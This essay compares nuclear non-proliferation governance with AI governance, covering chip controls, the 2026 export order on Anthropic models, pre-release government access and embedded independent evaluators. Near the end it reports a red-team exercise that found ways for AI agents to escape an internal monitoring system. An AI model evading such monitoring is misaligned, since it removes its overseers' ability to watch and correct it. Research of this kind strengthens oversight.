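NPT+ works only if outsiders can benefit from AI without access to the dangerous inputs. If ordinary businesses need the same chips as a dangerous training run, few countries will agree to go without them. Emery-Xu and colleagues also ask whether the incentive to take risks will level off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise attack, an extra warhead added little to their security, and they could agree to limit the number. Nobody knows whether the advantage from better AI will level off in the same way. If every improvement brings as much advantage as the last, member countries will keep racing each other, and keeping others out will not make the race safe.

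Members may also weaken the club themselves. During the Cold War, Western governments kept strict export controls on the Soviet bloc, but after the threat faded they replaced them with a looser system, the Wassenaar Arrangement. American sales of H200 chips to China in 2026 suggest that commercial pressure can loosen controls even while a rivalry continues.

Freely downloadable models create a further problem for NPT+ that nuclear suppliers never faced. In 1970, a country that wanted a power reactor usually had to accept a supplier's terms. A country denied the best AI in 2026 can refuse the terms, download a model that is some months behind, and use it for most purposes.

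The American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a related plan in 2024 called "Chips for Peace", after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. As Hatz describes it, participating countries would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI, sharing the benefits broadly, and restricting the supply of essential inputs to countries that stay out. The first commitment goes beyond the NPT, which asks the five recognised weapon states to negotiate towards disarmament but sets no safety rules for their arsenals. Sharing benefits needs care, as India's use of a Canadian research reactor for its 1974 nuclear test showed. Countries that shared AI as a service, keeping the chips and weights at home, could cut off a customer who misused it.

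### Three levers and a threat

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, borrow from both precedents at once. They want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states, and they propose three levers:

- Compute security would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there.
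- Information security would protect the weights of the most capable models, much as governments protect sensitive information about weapons.
- AI security would have companies detect and block malicious use, as DNA suppliers refuse orders for known pathogens.

Chip controls apply when a model is built, security when its weights are stored, and filters when people use it. Combining these controls is more sensible than applying one precedent to every stage, because a thief who steals the weights still needs chips to run them, and a paying customer still has to get past the filters. But publishing the weights defeats both the security and the filters. That leaves only chip controls, which can't stop a small group from running a single copy because it takes so little hardware.

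Hendrycks and colleagues justify the emphasis on chips with a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that compute matters, but it does not show how long a given ability will require the same amount, and that amount has been falling quickly. A licensing scheme could therefore slow a terrorist group for a time, but the same limit on chips would offer less protection each year.

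Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a version of nuclear deterrence to restrain the great powers. They expect any country that seems close to a monopoly on superintelligence to face sabotage by its rivals. This might begin with spying and tampering with training runs, and could end with missile strikes on data centres. Fear of sabotage would hold every country back, as fear of retaliation has held back nuclear powers. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, and think the threat would also give states leverage to demand inspections.

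Iran's recent history suggests that attacking a country's facilities makes it less willing to accept inspections. Since the 2025 strikes on its nuclear sites, Iran has kept inspectors away from the damaged ones. China or the United States would have much more bargaining power than Iran, but neither would be more willing to list its data centres after a rival had attacked some of them.

### Fear, ownership and the number of players

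Nuclear controls depended on political conditions as well as on scarce material. Hatz cites a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. They also blame the failure of the 1946 plan on Soviet suspicion that it would preserve American dominance. China could have the same suspicion of any agreement that froze the current American lead in chips.

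AI causes less shared fear than the bomb did. Vermeer notes that strategists could describe a nuclear war in detail, including the number of warheads and the winter that might follow. In 2024, he found accounts of an AI catastrophe much vaguer. Incidents such as AI-assisted break-ins at South Korean banks have since made the hazard more concrete, but they do not frighten governments as much as hydrogen bombs do.

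Ownership also differs. In 1946 the US Congress gave a federal commission ownership of the country's fissile material and forbade it to exchange information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy, whereas private companies own the leading American AI models. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of these companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Sam Altman or Dario Amodei can release a model that other people later use to do great harm, though neither can kill millions of people in half an hour. Gibbons notes that Americans are uneasy about leaving a launch to one person, and that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one to agree. Her comparison identifies a real problem, but the president's authority comes from law, while company heads have theirs mostly because no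 law limits it.

Private ownership could even make control easier. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that a government can fine a company or take it to court, whereas states often break treaties without being punished. A nuclear-style agreement suits the largest training runs because few companies can afford them, but many more can adapt a published model.

Nuclear policy specialists LaRoche and Panda (2026) conclude in their podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Nuclear history supports starting at home, since Congress put the American nuclear industry under federal control eleven years before the IAEA opened. A government also cannot make credible promises to a rival about AI training if it does not know what its own companies are training.

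Hatz still considers nuclear history useful. Her main finding from 43 works is that a comparison can be valuable without a close likeness. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, and make a bold proposal respectable by showing that serious people once considered something similar. It can also show what to avoid. Researchers can learn about AI by explaining why a successful nuclear policy would fail for it.

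That is a fair account of how scholars use the comparison, but politicians tend to use it only to point out similarities. For example, Gibbons quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025, and a congressional commission had already recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls, a standard tool against nuclear proliferation, to finished AI models. Anthropic received a letter, issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman, 2026) quotes the order as barring "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order covered Fable 5 even though it was a toned-down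 version for ordinary customers.

American citizens could in theory keep using both models, but Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Cody (2026) recounts in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*. US export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. This rule can work for centrifuge drawings that a few engineers consult, but it poorly suits a service with customers all over the world. Egan (2026), a former government lawyer, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

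The models came back on 1 July, nineteen days after the letter, once Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards and the government had lifted the controls. Cody takes the reversal as proof that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable abilities are available elsewhere. That is only partly convincing. Other companies certainly had strong models, but freely downloadable ones did not match Mythos 5 at hacking until November. The government also got the extra safeguards in return for lifting the order.

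Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, is the best-documented case, and Vermeer describes it at length. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop academics from spreading a powerful new encryption method. It asked the main federal science agency to stop funding the research and warned a professional society that a conference would break arms-export rules. After Congress held hearings, the NSA negotiated with universities, which agreed for a while to limited reviews.

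That consent faded as banks and online shops came to need encryption. The government classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted sales abroad, so American firms lost business to foreign competitors without such limits. Courts questioned whether officials could restrict the publication of code at all. The government dropped most of the controls within a few years of a critical National Academies report in 1996. Vermeer thinks the controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but the users who most worried the NSA could get it anyway. Some products kept a deliberately weak "export-grade" option, and researchers were still finding this security hole in 2015. He concludes that governments should be wary of any scheme that depends mainly on controlling software or model weights.

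Sherman's argument is strongest for models that anyone can download, because they spread just as encryption programs did. No export official in the 1990s could have recalled an encryption program from thousands of disks. But Anthropic held the weights of Mythos 5 and customers reached the model through its servers, so a single letter took it offline worldwide. A Chinese company that had already published its weights could have ignored a similar letter. The June order showed that a government can shut down a hosted model very quickly, and also that nationality is a bad way to decide who may use one.

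### Government access before release

A less drastic executive order, also from June 2026, called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It explicitly did not require a licence. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the order, OpenAI's limited release and the action against Anthropic as parts of a single de facto licensing system.

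The framework looks most like the review of risky biology, because government reviewers can examine the work and object before it goes ahead, without needing an inventory of materials. Its timing is closer to the 2011 bird flu dispute than to the current review of grant proposals, because the developer has already built the model and only its release is in question.

"Voluntary" cooperation also has a precedent in biotechnology, where drug companies followed the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines partly because they feared a harsher law. AI companies have a similar reason to cooperate because they now know that the Commerce Department can shut down a product overnight.

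Thirty days is short for some of the most important questions. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, took eight weeks, so reviewers will have to rely on quicker tests at a computer. The framework's reported gap for open-weight models is more serious, because a check before release matters most for those models.

Outsiders cannot judge how well the reviews work. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). By contrast, the NIH published its guidelines in 1976, so any scientist could read them and object that they were too strict or too lax. Some secrecy about test results is reasonable, since attackers could use a list of what a model can do for them, but it is harder to see why the procedure should be secret.

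### Examiners inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to independent evaluation. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

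In their daily work, these assessors resemble the IAEA inspectors who work around the clock at the largest reprocessing plants. They can learn about a model while the company is still developing it, and they can see how staff use it internally, which a test before release would miss. Chip inspectors would not see a model's development or its internal use. But IAEA inspectors enter plants under a treaty, and bank examiners have legal authority for every request. The AI assessors are there because the companies agreed to have them, so their legal position is closer to the biologists' self-regulation.

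Outside access can still lead a company to change its practices. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes an earlier three-week test of how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents, conducted by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

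A second case shows how much a company can withhold from the public. In November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, since a report on how to accelerate AI research could speed up the race. The IAEA also keeps industrial secrets out of its public reports, but it answers to its member governments, whereas METR answers to no public body. No federal law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep METR's assessors.
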